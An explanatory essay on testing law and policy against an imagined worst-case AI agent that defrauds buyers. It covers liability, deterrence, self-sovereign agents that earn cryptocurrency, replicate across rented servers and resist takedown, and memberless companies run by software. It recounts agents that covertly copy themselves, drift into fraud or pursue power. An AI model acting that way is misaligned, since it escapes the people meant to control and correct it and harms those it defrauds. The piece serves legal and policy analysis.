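# Testing law and policy against a hypothetical worst-case AI agent

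## What is a hypothetical worst-case AI agent, and what question does it answer?

A hypothetical worst-case AI agent is an imagined piece of software that some lawyers and policy researchers use to test rules. They give it a harmful aim and a combination of abilities that current technology has or that researchers take seriously. They then ask what a given law or public authority could do about it, to find out whether the rule would fail in a severe case and, if so, where. This kind of stress test has no agreed name or standard procedure.

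AI agents are now ordinary commercial products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines them as systems that can act independently to pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools and with limited human oversight. The paper opens with an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic handed over to its model Claude, which chose the stock, set the prices and managed the inventory. Claude also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console.

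The sums are trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues draw a legal point from them. The European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear bounds when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility among people and firms in known roles. Even an incompetent AI shopkeeper strains those assumptions, and a worst-case agent strains them much further because it is both capable and harmful.

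Agency in software is a matter of degree. According to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a system is more agentic when its goals and surroundings are more complex, when it makes and revises more of its own plans, and when it acts more directly instead of advising a person. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion ranks high on all of these, while a chatbot that coaches a hacker ranks low on direct action. An agent can affect the physical world without a robot body by hiring people online or ordering goods for delivery.

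### The legal vocabulary

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before programmers used it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that in law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, by consent and subject to the principal's control. The agent's acts can then bind the principal. An AI agent in the programmers' sense may have no principal, or one who stays hidden, so calling it an "agent" doesn't establish who is responsible for it.

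Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name, which includes owning things, signing contracts, suing and being sued. People and companies have it but software does not, so the victim of an AI agent cannot sue the agent. Most serious crimes also require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Toner and colleagues list both the personhood of agents and their "state of mind" among the points that lawyers are likely to dispute. Strict liability avoids the dispute over state of mind for some harms, because the victim need not prove that the defendant was at fault, but the victim still needs a legal person to sue.

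Sometimes there are several possible defendants and it seems unfair to blame any of them. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions divide control between maker and user. If a householder uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the householder is responsible; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division fails when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer installed a sound algorithm, but the elevator has since changed its own parameters in response to traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, which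 leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person meets the legal or moral conditions of responsibility.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it needs to be in law. A legislature can make the elevator's manufacturer pay without proof of fault, and Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be held responsible for failing to warn buyers of the danger. The moral problem remains, because the manufacturer is paying for something it could not have prevented. A worst-case agent can raise a different problem, since the people who built or launched it may be fully to blame but impossible to find or unable to pay.

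### Forecasts, threat models and stories

Some forecasts also describe dangerous AI systems that do not exist. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* concerns an imagined successor to the language model GPT-4, trained in 2030, with the superhuman skill at programming, hacking and persuasion that its author thought we might expect by then. If the models of 2030 lack those skills, the forecast will have been wrong. By contrast, describing a worst-case agent involves no date and no claim that anyone will build it. The agent's probability matters later, when somebody has to decide how much to spend on closing a gap in law or policy.

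*Signals in the Noise* (2026) is a threat model, a description of an adversary for people who must detect or stop it. It deals with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. It covers what an uncontrolled agent would need, what it would do, and how it would differ from the criminals, spies and insiders analysts already know. This information is useful for detection. A stress test can use the same agent, but it produces a finding about a rule, for instance that a fraud statute leaves the buyer with nobody to sue.

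Fiction is freer than either, because a story can begin after machines have acquired the power to legislate. *Gnirut* (Viganò and Sempreboni, 2018) conceives a plot for an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which intelligent machines have passed a law that forbids humans to practise a number of professions. A stress test that began there would show very little about present law, because it would skip the question of whether machines could acquire that power. A stress test is closer to a thought experiment. Like fiction, a thought experiment usually tells a story, but *Thought Experiments*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible, distinguishes it from fantasies and daydreams by its aim of producing knowledge.

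Experiments on real agents provide evidence about what agents can do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, reports a two-week investigation that found ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents, and it ends with the question of who bears responsibility for them. A hypothetical worst-case agent is used to study a separate question, which is how a court would deal with the damage.

### The argument, step by step

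The claim is conditional. If an agent of this kind acted, would this rule prevent the harm, deter it, punish someone for it, or compensate the victim? Suppose that an agent advertises goods that do not exist, collects 5,000 dollars in deposits and disappears. The rule under test is a fraud statute that provides for a fine and a refund. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Such an agent is possible.
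2. Applied to it, the statute produces no fine and no refund, because nobody can name a defendant.
3. That result is unacceptable.
4. So the legislature should change the statute, or somebody should give a reason for leaving the gap open.

A critic can deny any one of these and accept the rest.

Desai and Riedl in effect deny the first step. They discuss hypotheticals by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, including one in which a student asks an agent for help coping with a boring class and the agent calls in a bomb threat. They answer that software already limits such conduct in two ways: through the interfaces programs use to make requests of each other, and through the training developers use to align a model's behaviour with human values. These limits work better against accidents than against malice. A restaurant's ordering interface can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas no matter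 who built the agent, but training in good values gives no protection against an agent whose builder left it out. The first step is easier to argue about in pieces, because holding money and hiring people are separate components of an agent and a researcher can look for evidence on each.

Someone who denies the second step is saying that the researcher has read the law too narrowly. For example, the buyers might have a claim against the marketplace that carried the advertisement, or the police might be able to trace the deposits through a payment firm that had to check its customer's identity. Only research into a particular country's law will settle this.

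The third step is a judgement of value. Societies often reject it, though doing so sounds callous. Matthias observes that when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost collectively. Taxation and insurance are two ways of spreading that cost. He also describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by allowing more false alarms, which people accept because they judge the benefits to be greater. Society might tolerate a few 5,000-dollar frauds for the same reason, but probably not ten thousand copies of the agent, each collecting deposits.

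Someone may also accept the first three steps but argue that every available remedy is worse than the problem. Requiring all online sellers to prove their identity in person, for example, would close the gap but also put many honest small sellers out of business.

Philosophers have studied the logic of arguments of this kind. *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments* (Mulder and Muller, 2023) examines the philosopher Roy Sorensen's schema for thought experiments that refute a theory. The schema has five premises: (1) the theory is true; (2) the theory implies that some claim I holds necessarily; (3) if claim I held in an imagined case C, a consequence W would follow; (4) W is impossible; and (5) C is possible. Sorensen took these premises to be inconsistent, so anyone who wants to keep the theory must reject another premise.

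Mulder and Muller prove that, strictly speaking, all five claims can be true at once. They adopt David Lewis's account, which tests "if C were so, W would be so" by checking whether W holds in the situations where C holds and that are sufficiently similar to the actual world. If C holds only in situations too dissimilar to count, the conditional is true by default and does not count against the theory. They restore the contradiction by adding the premise that if I and C are possible together, and W would follow from them, then W is possible too.

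This technical repair has a practical counterpart in law. Because bare possibility is too weak for step 1, the imagined agent is restricted to existing technology and serious theory, which is meant to keep it close enough to the actual world to count. An agent that could break any encryption in a second is conceivable, and many banking rules would fail against it, but a legislator would learn almost nothing about banking rules from that.

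Defenders of a rule can also use the comparison with philosophy. A single possible exception refutes a claim that something must be true. But no sensible legislature claims that its fraud statute stops every fraud, so an agent that evades the statute does not refute it. The critic still has to show, in steps 3 and 4, that the gap is serious enough to be worth fixing.

### Hume's knave and Holmes's bad man

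People designed rules around the worst party long before computers existed. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported an established maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave, with no aim except private interest. Alexander Hamilton later quoted Hume's words. Hume found it strange that the maxim should be "true in politics" but "false in fact". He argued that men are more honest in private than in public life, because a man who serves his party is sure of its approval and soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. He added that self-interest has to move only a majority of an assembly for the whole body to act as if no member cared about the public.

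The maxim is therefore a design assumption, and the fact that most agents are harmless does not refute it. But Hume's reason for adopting it concerns groups of people, so applying it to software needs a separate reason. One plausible reason is that people can choose which agent to use, and someone who wants to defraud buyers will look for the one that the rules handle worst rather than an average one.

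The same essay gives stress testers a reason for caution. The maxim implies that the House of Commons should have taken over the rest of the British constitution, since it alone could grant money and could attach conditions to every grant. Hume explained that it had not done so because the crown had so many offices to give away that a takeover would go against the interest of most individual members. The constitution failed the test as formally designed, but a restraint outside the formal division of powers preserved it. Anyone who wants to deny step 2 could look for similar restraints.

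The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the address *The Path of the Law* at the Boston University School of Law in 1897 (*Holmes on Law and Morality*). He told his audience that to know the law and nothing else, "you must look at it as a bad ...". The bad man does not share his neighbours' ethics and cares only about what the courts will do to him. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that he will suffer if he does certain things, and a fine is much the same as a tax of the same amount. A statute that the authorities cannot enforce amounts to "empty words".

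Holmes also remarked that a lawyer stating a case doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat, because the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. Likewise, a worst-case agent's cunning or malice belongs in its description only if some rule depends on it.

Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Holmes did think law was connected to morality, and in the same address he called it "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". The bad man is a device for seeing how a rule affects someone whom conscience does not restrain, and the overstatement matters little for that limited purpose.

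*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) applies Holmes's bad man to robotics through the firms that build robots, which legal incentives can influence because they pursue profit. If the machine itself takes the bad man's place, we can no longer assume that it cares about legal penalties. Holmes assumed that his bad man would care a good deal about avoiding payments and staying out of jail, and Hume's knave can likewise be governed through his avarice. An AI agent has no body to lock up and may own nothing, and whether a threat changes its behaviour depends on how its builders made it.

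### When a fine deters

Some invented numbers show how much rests on that premise. Let the fraud bring in 5,000 dollars, let the fine be 100,000 dollars, and let the chance of having to pay it be 10%. The expected fine is 0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 dollars, twice the gain, so an offender who weighs only money will leave the fraud alone. In general a fine deters such an offender when

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the amount that the court can actually collect, and G is the gain. With these figures the fine stops deterring once p falls to 5%.

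| Offender | Chance of having to pay (p) | Collectable amount (F) | Expected cost | Does it outweigh 5,000 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with ample assets | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Seller whom nobody can identify | 0% | 100,000 | 0 | No |
| Seller who owns 2,000 dollars | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | No |

Raising the fine for the fraud to ten million dollars would change nothing for a seller whom nobody can identify or one who has only 2,000 dollars. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) asks whom you would pursue if an AI agent sold you faulty goods or made off with your deposit. A higher fine doesn't answer that question. Making agents traceable to a person would raise p, and compulsory insurance would at least give the victim a source of compensation.

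The calculation also shows that deterrence can still work when an AI agent commits the fraud. If a person with assets launched the agent, and the authorities can find that person and collect the fine one time in ten, the person faces the same expected cost of 10,000 dollars as any other fraudster. The problem arises when the rule applies only to the agent, or to someone who is well hidden or has no assets.

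Even then, the buyers may be protected in other ways. A payment firm that holds each deposit until the goods arrive would prevent the fraud without knowing who was behind it. A fund that all sellers pay into would compensate the victims. Neither measure would punish anyone, and whether that matters depends on what the legislature wanted the statute to do.

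## How is such an agent put together from existing technology and theory?

A payment firm that holds deposits protects buyers only if their money passes through it, so it can't protect them when an agent takes cryptocurrency directly into its own wallet. Details like this can determine the result of a stress test, so whoever constructs the agent has to say exactly what it can do and show that each ability is realistic.

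In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put together a hypothetical agent from technology already on sale or in use. They ask whether an AI system could earn enough to cover its running costs and keep operating after the person who launched it loses interest or disappears. They do not call the agent a worst case or test a particular statute on it.

### An agent that pays its own way

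Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces, without people taking part in its day-to-day operation. It would also move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party could easily shut it down, and it would change its methods when conditions changed. They describe four levels of development leading to such an agent.

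| Level | What the agent can do | What it would take to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools and carries out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts and computers | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2 | Controls a wallet and earns at least what it spends | Shutting down the one server or account it runs on |
| 3 | Rents new servers and starts copies of itself there | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
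| 4 | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategies and code | Action by several companies or authorities, because none controls it alone |

To reach Level 2 the agent has to break even:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right-hand side is the total it pays over that period for running the AI model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars within a week. They also mention MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model can run for roughly a dollar an hour, which comes to about 168 dollars a week. An agent with that income and that model would have about 32 dollars left for everything else. The figures come from different systems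 and from people with something to advertise, so they show only that income and costs can be of similar size.

At Level 3 the agent survives through its copies. Qu and colleagues give the condition as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown),

meaning that new copies start faster than other people remove them. This is a little too generous to the agent. Suppose that each copy independently starts new ones at an average rate of 1.25 a week, while other people remove each copy at an average rate of 1 a week. The condition holds. But in the standard mathematical model of such populations, a line that begins with a single copy still dies out with probability 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80%, because the early copies may all disappear before they multiply. With ten copies at the start, the probability is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The model also assumes that copies disappear independently of each other. If they all rent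 from one server company, one decision by that company could end the whole line.

Level 4 adds a self-correction loop. The agent monitors its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its strategy or code, tests it, installs it, and reverses it if results get worse.

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the agent's revenue. Each copy may keep its own wallet and all its revenue. The copies may share one wallet with the developer, who can then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax. The first arrangement leaves a victim with the least to recover. But they expect the two that pay the developer to appear earlier, because developers want to make money. So the version that would strain the law most is probably not the one businesses will build first, and an early case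 may well have a defendant who profited.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their evidence. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance work, the agent Manus succeeded at only 2.5% of the projects. No comprehensive benchmark measured income and costs together. Small early errors could build up over a long job and ruin the result, and an agent that changed its own instructions might get worse at things it used to do well.

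Their doubt about long jobs is now less justified. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about an hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. These are mostly software tasks that a program can score, and they are very different from keeping a business solvent. Still, a 50% success rate matters less in work where a failed attempt has minor consequences, such as posting advertisements.

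The paper also answers several objections to the idea that anyone will launch such an agent:

- Developers might not want something they cannot control. Qu and colleagues reply that deployed agents already suffer when platforms suspend their accounts, so independence could make an agent more profitable. Other people may release one as an experiment.
- Costs might exceed income. But the agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time.
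- Cloud companies and governments might shut agents out. That would affect how many there are, they argue, and would not rule them out altogether.
- Legal liability might deter people from launching them. It will have little effect on people who are anonymous, ideological or malicious.
- Such agents might be too rare to matter. Early malware was rare too.

Most of these replies support the claim that a few such agents could exist, which is enough to start a stress test. The reply about platforms is weaker than it looks, because an agent that avoids the large platforms also gives up their customers.

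### Three older constructions

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out general guidelines for creating a malevolent AI. The approach comes from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that defenders can prepare for them. The paper omits any detail that would help a criminal, was not obvious and could not be fixed quickly. It lists eleven kinds of people who might want such a system, from militaries and criminals to doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers seeking funding. The guidelines mostly reverse safety advice. The builder releases the system onto public networks untested, gives it unlimited personal information, sets goals that nobody has checked for side effects and puts it in charge of critical infrastructure. The builder also keeps the code secret and works to prevent any expert oversight board. The system could then run a network of ordinary-looking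 companies whose employees do not know who or what controls them.

Pistono and Yampolskiy were right that some people would build harmful agents on purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the agentic commons* notes that someone made an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT soon after GPT models became widely available. Secret code has mattered less than they expected. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes services that sell access to open-weight models, whose parameters are public, for cryptocurrency and without an account. Pistono and Yampolskiy partly anticipated this, conceding that open code might let less skilled people turn a safe product into a dangerous one.

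The more basic problem with using their agent in a stress test is that its powers have no limit. It can stage several coups at once and predict which behaviour would make observers suspicious. If a law failed against it, nobody could say which of its abilities had caused the failure.

Haney (2018), in *The Perils and Promises of Artificial General Intelligence*, is more specific about the technology. He starts from deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and a neural network estimates what each action is worth. The best possible estimates satisfy the Bellman equation:

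Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′)]

The value of taking action a in situation s is the expected sum of the immediate reward r and γ times the value of the best action in the next situation, s′, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For example, a program that trades shares might get a reward of 10 for selling now. Holding might bring no immediate reward but lead to a situation in which the best action is worth 12. With γ = 0.9, holding is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the program holds.

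Programs of this type already traded shares when Haney wrote. He supposed that an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can accomplish any goal, could manipulate markets well enough to give one owner enormous wealth and eventually political power. He saw three resulting problems for regulators. The "competition" problem is that strict American rules may let China or Russia build the system first. The "lone wolf" problem is that a single person might make the breakthrough where regulators aren't looking. The "control" problem is that engineers may misuse what they have learned, or that the system's creator may be unable to restrain it.

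The argument is weakest in the step from the equation to the market manipulation. The Bellman equation describes the best action, but it doesn't show that any program can find that action in something as complicated as an economy. Haney himself notes that computing the value of every action in an Atari game would take tremendous computing power, which is why the programs use a neural network to approximate those values.

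Haney also thought deep reinforcement learning was the clearest path to general intelligence. Today's agents developed from large language models instead, although developers use reinforcement learning to train them. The three problems still mostly apply. Training a leading model takes a wealthy company, so a lone wolf training one is less plausible than Haney feared, but one person can assemble an agent from a model someone else trained.

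*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* provides a third construction, GPT2030, an imagined successor to GPT-4. The paper also uses a stronger version, GPT2030++, which has human-level planning and decision-making as well as superhuman hacking and persuasion, and which can copy itself and share what each copy learns. Specialists were consulted on the paper's four stories about how GPT2030++ might cause a catastrophe. In one story, it spreads across hijacked computers. Systems engineers said that running a large model on ordinary consumer machines would be about a thousand times less efficient than on specialised hardware, and found a data centre more plausible. Biologists leaned towards thinking that the story about terrorists and an engineered virus was infeasible as written. Both answers concerned whether abilities that sound plausible separately would work together, and a lawyer's hypothetical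 needs the same check.

It is too early to score a forecast for 2030, but METR's time horizons lend support to the assumption about planning. The assumption about hacking gained support in July 2026, when, according to METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Choosing the rule and the components

The designer has to choose the rule first, because it determines which abilities the agent needs. For example, Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law depends on tracing things to their owners. When nobody can trace abandoned property to its original owner, the law can efficiently assign it to somebody else, but AI systems that copy themselves and do business independently complicate this. An agent for testing those rules has to earn things and copy itself, but it need not deceive anyone. To test a fraud statute,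 the agent would have to deceive buyers and might not need to copy itself.

The example agent must be suitable for testing several rules, so it has five components: a broad profit goal, cryptocurrency, a company in whose name it makes contracts, the ability to hire people online, and copies on rented servers. An unidentified person started it, told it to make as much money as possible, transferred some cryptocurrency to it and stopped supervising it. That person never told it to break the law. One of its businesses collects deposits for goods it does not have, because this pays better than honest trade.

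A court would want to know more about the people and records around each component than about the software. It would ask who chose the goal and how they worded it, who else can use the key to the wallet, whose name is on the company's papers, what the hired people knew about the job, and who pays for the servers.

The person who started the agent could lose control of it without meaning to. *Outlaw Code*, a short forum post about software that no human can turn off, imagines someone who carelessly lets an AI model set up a server. The software secretly rents a second server and runs a copy of itself there. The person notices that the bill is twice what it should be but pays it anyway. In another of the post's stories, programs that run online shops buy themselves "by mistake or mischief". The post also gives a real example of software that nobody can turn off, a botnet whose controller is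 in jail.

### Grading the evidence

A speculative component is easy to overlook in a list of familiar ones, so it helps to grade each ability by the evidence for it. The four grades are observed in use, demonstrated in controlled tests, extrapolated from what exists, and purely theoretical. The grades for the example agent are as follows.

| Component | Grade | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
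| Broad profit goal | Seen in use | People have told agents to run a shop, trade and do freelance work | Whether an agent can earn a steady profit |
| Cryptocurrency | Seen in use | Truth Terminal, an AI agent with its own wallet | Whether the money stays out of a court's reach |
| Contracts through a company | Extrapolated | Companies already make contracts by software | Whether a company can run with no human in control |
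| Hiring people online | Seen in use | RentAHuman, a platform where agents can hire people | Whether people would do harmful jobs |
| Copies on rented servers | Shown in controlled tests | Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute | Whether copies survive efforts to remove them |
| All five together | Extrapolated | The analysis by Qu and colleagues | Whether any agent can combine them for long |

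The profit goal shows why pursuing a goal and achieving it need separate grades. Hadfield's article on law-free agents discusses an agent, imagined by the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, that would turn $100,000 into $1 million. Anthropic's vending-machine agent had a modest version of the same goal and lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that this was a routine evaluation, not designed as a stress test, so the failure is good evidence that running even a small shop was hard for an agent at the time. The example agent has less to do because it never delivers the goods and so has no stock to manage.

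The evidence on cryptocurrency is stronger. A network of computers records every payment on a shared ledger, the blockchain, and whoever holds the secret key to an address controls the money there. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, report that the exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents with wallets in the summer of 2024. Truth Terminal, another of their cases, received a wallet containing a joke currency called GOAT and began to promote the currency. The agent's holding rose above a million dollars in value. This is good evidence that an agent can hold money, but not that it can support itself, since few agents will benefit from a speculative craze.

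Marino and Juels trace the danger to four properties of blockchains. No government or bank controls a blockchain, nobody can alter its records, users appear under pseudonyms, and strangers can do business without trusting each other. They argue that these properties create three new routes to harm when AI agents use blockchains, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) appears to contradict them by saying that current agents cannot hold assets or receive payments directly. Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "hold". Software has no legal identity and so owns nothing, but it can have the only working key. This combination is the worst one for the defrauded buyers, because the agent controls the money and there may be no owner whom a court could order to hand it over.

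Blockchain transactions can be reversed, so Marino and Juels go too far when they say that nobody can ever reverse one or freeze an account. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) mentions the halting of The DAO, a rogue program on a blockchain, in 2016, which took a "hard fork", a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. But nobody will do that for buyers who have lost 5,000 dollars. A more realistic place to intervene, which Marino and Juels also identify, is an exchange where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many exchanges have to check their customers' identities, though some do it badly.

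The evidence that an agent could copy itself needs the most careful grading. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models on self-replication in controlled settings and cautions against treating success there as success in the real world. According to Marino and Juels, METR's tests for self-replication include whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, since a copy has to pay for its computer. These tests are good evidence about separate tasks, but outside the laboratory a copy also has to get past identity checks, keep paying its bills and avoid attention for months.

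*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun, a live experiment in which agents evolve on a blockchain, as proof that agents already pay for their own computing with no human able to stop them. Part of the technology is a sealed area of a computer chip. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explains that an agent can create its keys inside this area, where even the person who deployed it cannot see or extract them. That makes the keys hard to steal or seize, but the computer's owner can still unplug the machine, and then the agent survives only if a copy is running elsewhere. Qu and colleagues, who also discuss Spore.fun, are more cautious because most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, which a single platform's policy change could end.

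### Why would it do harm?

An agent with all five components might still run an honest business. The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets out three conditions that are a useful checklist here: capability, propensity and opportunity. The grades above mostly concern capability. Opportunity depends on the agent's surroundings, such as whether a server company will rent to a customer it has not identified. Propensity is the tendency to act harmfully, and explaining it requires a separate theory.

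The simplest explanation for such an agent's motive is that a malicious user supplies it. The Foundation for American Innovation imagines a rejected lover who gives a "mal-bot" his former partner's photographs, location, worst fears and food allergies. But a malicious user makes the test easier for the law to pass. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes groups of agents that people design for crime from groups in which crime emerges unexpectedly, and finds criminal liability relatively clear for the first kind. So in the example, the person behind the agent gives it no criminal instructions.

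A second theory is that the developer specifies the goal badly and the agent finds a shortcut that nobody wanted. In an example Marino and Juels cite, an agent told to get as many reposts as possible on the social network X might learn that abusive posts work best. They also imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency and starts a pyramid scheme. The scheme runs as a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out automatically and that even its creator cannot alter.

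The theory that has worried philosophers most is instrumental convergence. Money and power help achieve most goals, so agents with very different goals may all try to get them. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio likewise considers systems that pursue given goals the most likely rogue AIs. None of this requires the agent to be conscious, and Qu and colleagues assume that it is not.

The example agent relies on the badly specified goal, because "make as much money as possible" leaves out everything else its owner presumably cares about. Some of the evidence for this theory is direct, since *Agents of Chaos* documented real agents failing to interpret a goal correctly. Qu and colleagues go further and argue that an agent with a profit goal might drift into crime because crime pays better. But the cases they cite, such as spam and phishing, show people using language models for dishonest purposes,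 not an agent that began honestly and changed. Qu and colleagues also expect good training to make such drift much less likely, though not impossible. The example agent's propensity to commit fraud therefore deserves a grade no higher than "extrapolated", even if there is strong evidence that such an agent could have a wallet.

### Do the components work together?

The components may not work together even if each is realistic, and the first thing to check is how the example agent takes payment. If it takes only cryptocurrency, it avoids the banks' identity checks but loses buyers who want to pay by card. If it takes cards, a payment firm may know whose account the money goes to. It could take both, but then some deposits will be easier to recover than others.

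A company makes the agent look respectable to buyers and lets it sign contracts, but registering one usually leaves a name and address on file, which could expose a person who wants to stay hidden. The people the agent hires may also remember what it asked them to do, and the payments to them may be traceable.

The copies have to agree on who spends what. If they share a wallet, anyone with the key can bankrupt them all, and if each has its own, they may compete for the same buyers. Twenty copies cost about twenty times as much to run as one, but twenty identical shops will not sell twenty times as much. A court may also find it hard to decide, as a question of fact, whether a copy that has changed its own code is still the agent that took the deposit.

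If the agent uses an AI model that runs on a developer's servers, the developer can close its account. If it runs an open-weight model on a rented server, no developer can do that, but the agent is limited to what open-weight models can do. The example agent uses an open-weight model, so evidence from the best commercial systems shows what it might be able to do later and is weaker evidence of what it can do now.

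### Changing one component at a time

Once the combination holds up, the tester changes one component and applies the rule again. In the earlier example, the rule is the fraud statute, and the buyers lost 5,000 dollars in deposits.

If the agent kept its money in an ordinary bank account instead of cryptocurrency, a court might be able to freeze the money and return it, even if nobody ever found the person who started the agent. If that person were identified and had assets, the buyers could sue them, wherever the deposits had gone. If the agent could not copy itself, the police could stop it more easily because they would need to find only one server, but the buyers would be no closer to a refund. Removing its ability to hire people would change nothing for these buyers, because the fraud needed no deliveries. The problem for this statute therefore comes from the hidden person and the unreachable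 money. Because this finding does not depend on self-replication, the objection that self-replication is too speculative does not count against it.

The method can miss a component that has a substitute. Suppose the agent can hide deposits either in cryptocurrency or in its company's account abroad. If the tester removes either one and leaves the other, the buyers stay unpaid. The tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters, when removing both would have produced the refund. The tester can avoid this mistake by also removing components in pairs, and five components make only ten pairs.

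## Could an agent hide behind a company that no human controls?

The example agent makes its contracts through a company, and the evidence for this component is weakest on whether a company can run with no human in control. If it can, the agent could rent an office, open a bank account and sue people who owe it money, under a name like any other small firm's. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that ordinary business statutes already allow such companies.

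### Bayern's memberless company

Bayern uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners, called members, generally do not have to pay its debts. An operating agreement, a contract that the members can usually keep private, determines how the company makes decisions. The company, unlike the software, is a legal person.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps:

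1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The second step resembles ordinary business practice. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), an earlier article by Bayern, argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. Business owners already receive payments that software calculates using formulas none of them follows in detail. If an operating agreement treats the software's acceptance of an order as the company's own, the company has a contract with the buyer once the software accepts. After the third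 step, the company owns the software that controls it.

Bayern does not assume advanced AI, and his examples of what could run such a company include a simple program that brokers cloud computing. The company would need some way to answer lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant that never responds, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The company would also remain subject to outside regulation, and the state could still sue to dissolve it. It would lack only a person inside with the power to overrule the software.

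### How long can a company have no members?

Most of the criticism concerns the fourth step, because LLC statutes generally specify what happens when the last member leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

Bayern's answer depends on the difference between mandatory rules, which bind everyone, and default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The uniform act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. The list includes some dissolution rules, but not the 90-day rule. According to the official comment on the act's 2013 version, the dissolution section consists of default rules, except for the parts on dissolution by a court or by the state. On this reading, a founder could replace 90 days with a thousand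 years or delete the limit.

In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, Bayern also relies on New York's statute, which mentions a period of 180 days after the last member leaves, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". This is weaker support than it first appears, because the period is part of an exception to the rule that a company dissolves when it has no members. It looks like time to find a successor, and a court might not let a founder make it permanent. Even LoPucki, a law professor who thinks that software can control companies and is alarmed by it, calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform acts questionable.

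Bayern has a fallback if he loses this argument. Dissolution starts a period of winding up before the company ends. This period can last for years, and non-members can manage the company during it, so a contract could leave the software in charge then too.

The dispute may not matter for the example agent. Its fraud will probably attract complaints within weeks, and the uniform act lets the company go 90 days without members even if the founder changes nothing. Being able to keep a company without members permanently matters more for an agent that plans to build up wealth slowly.

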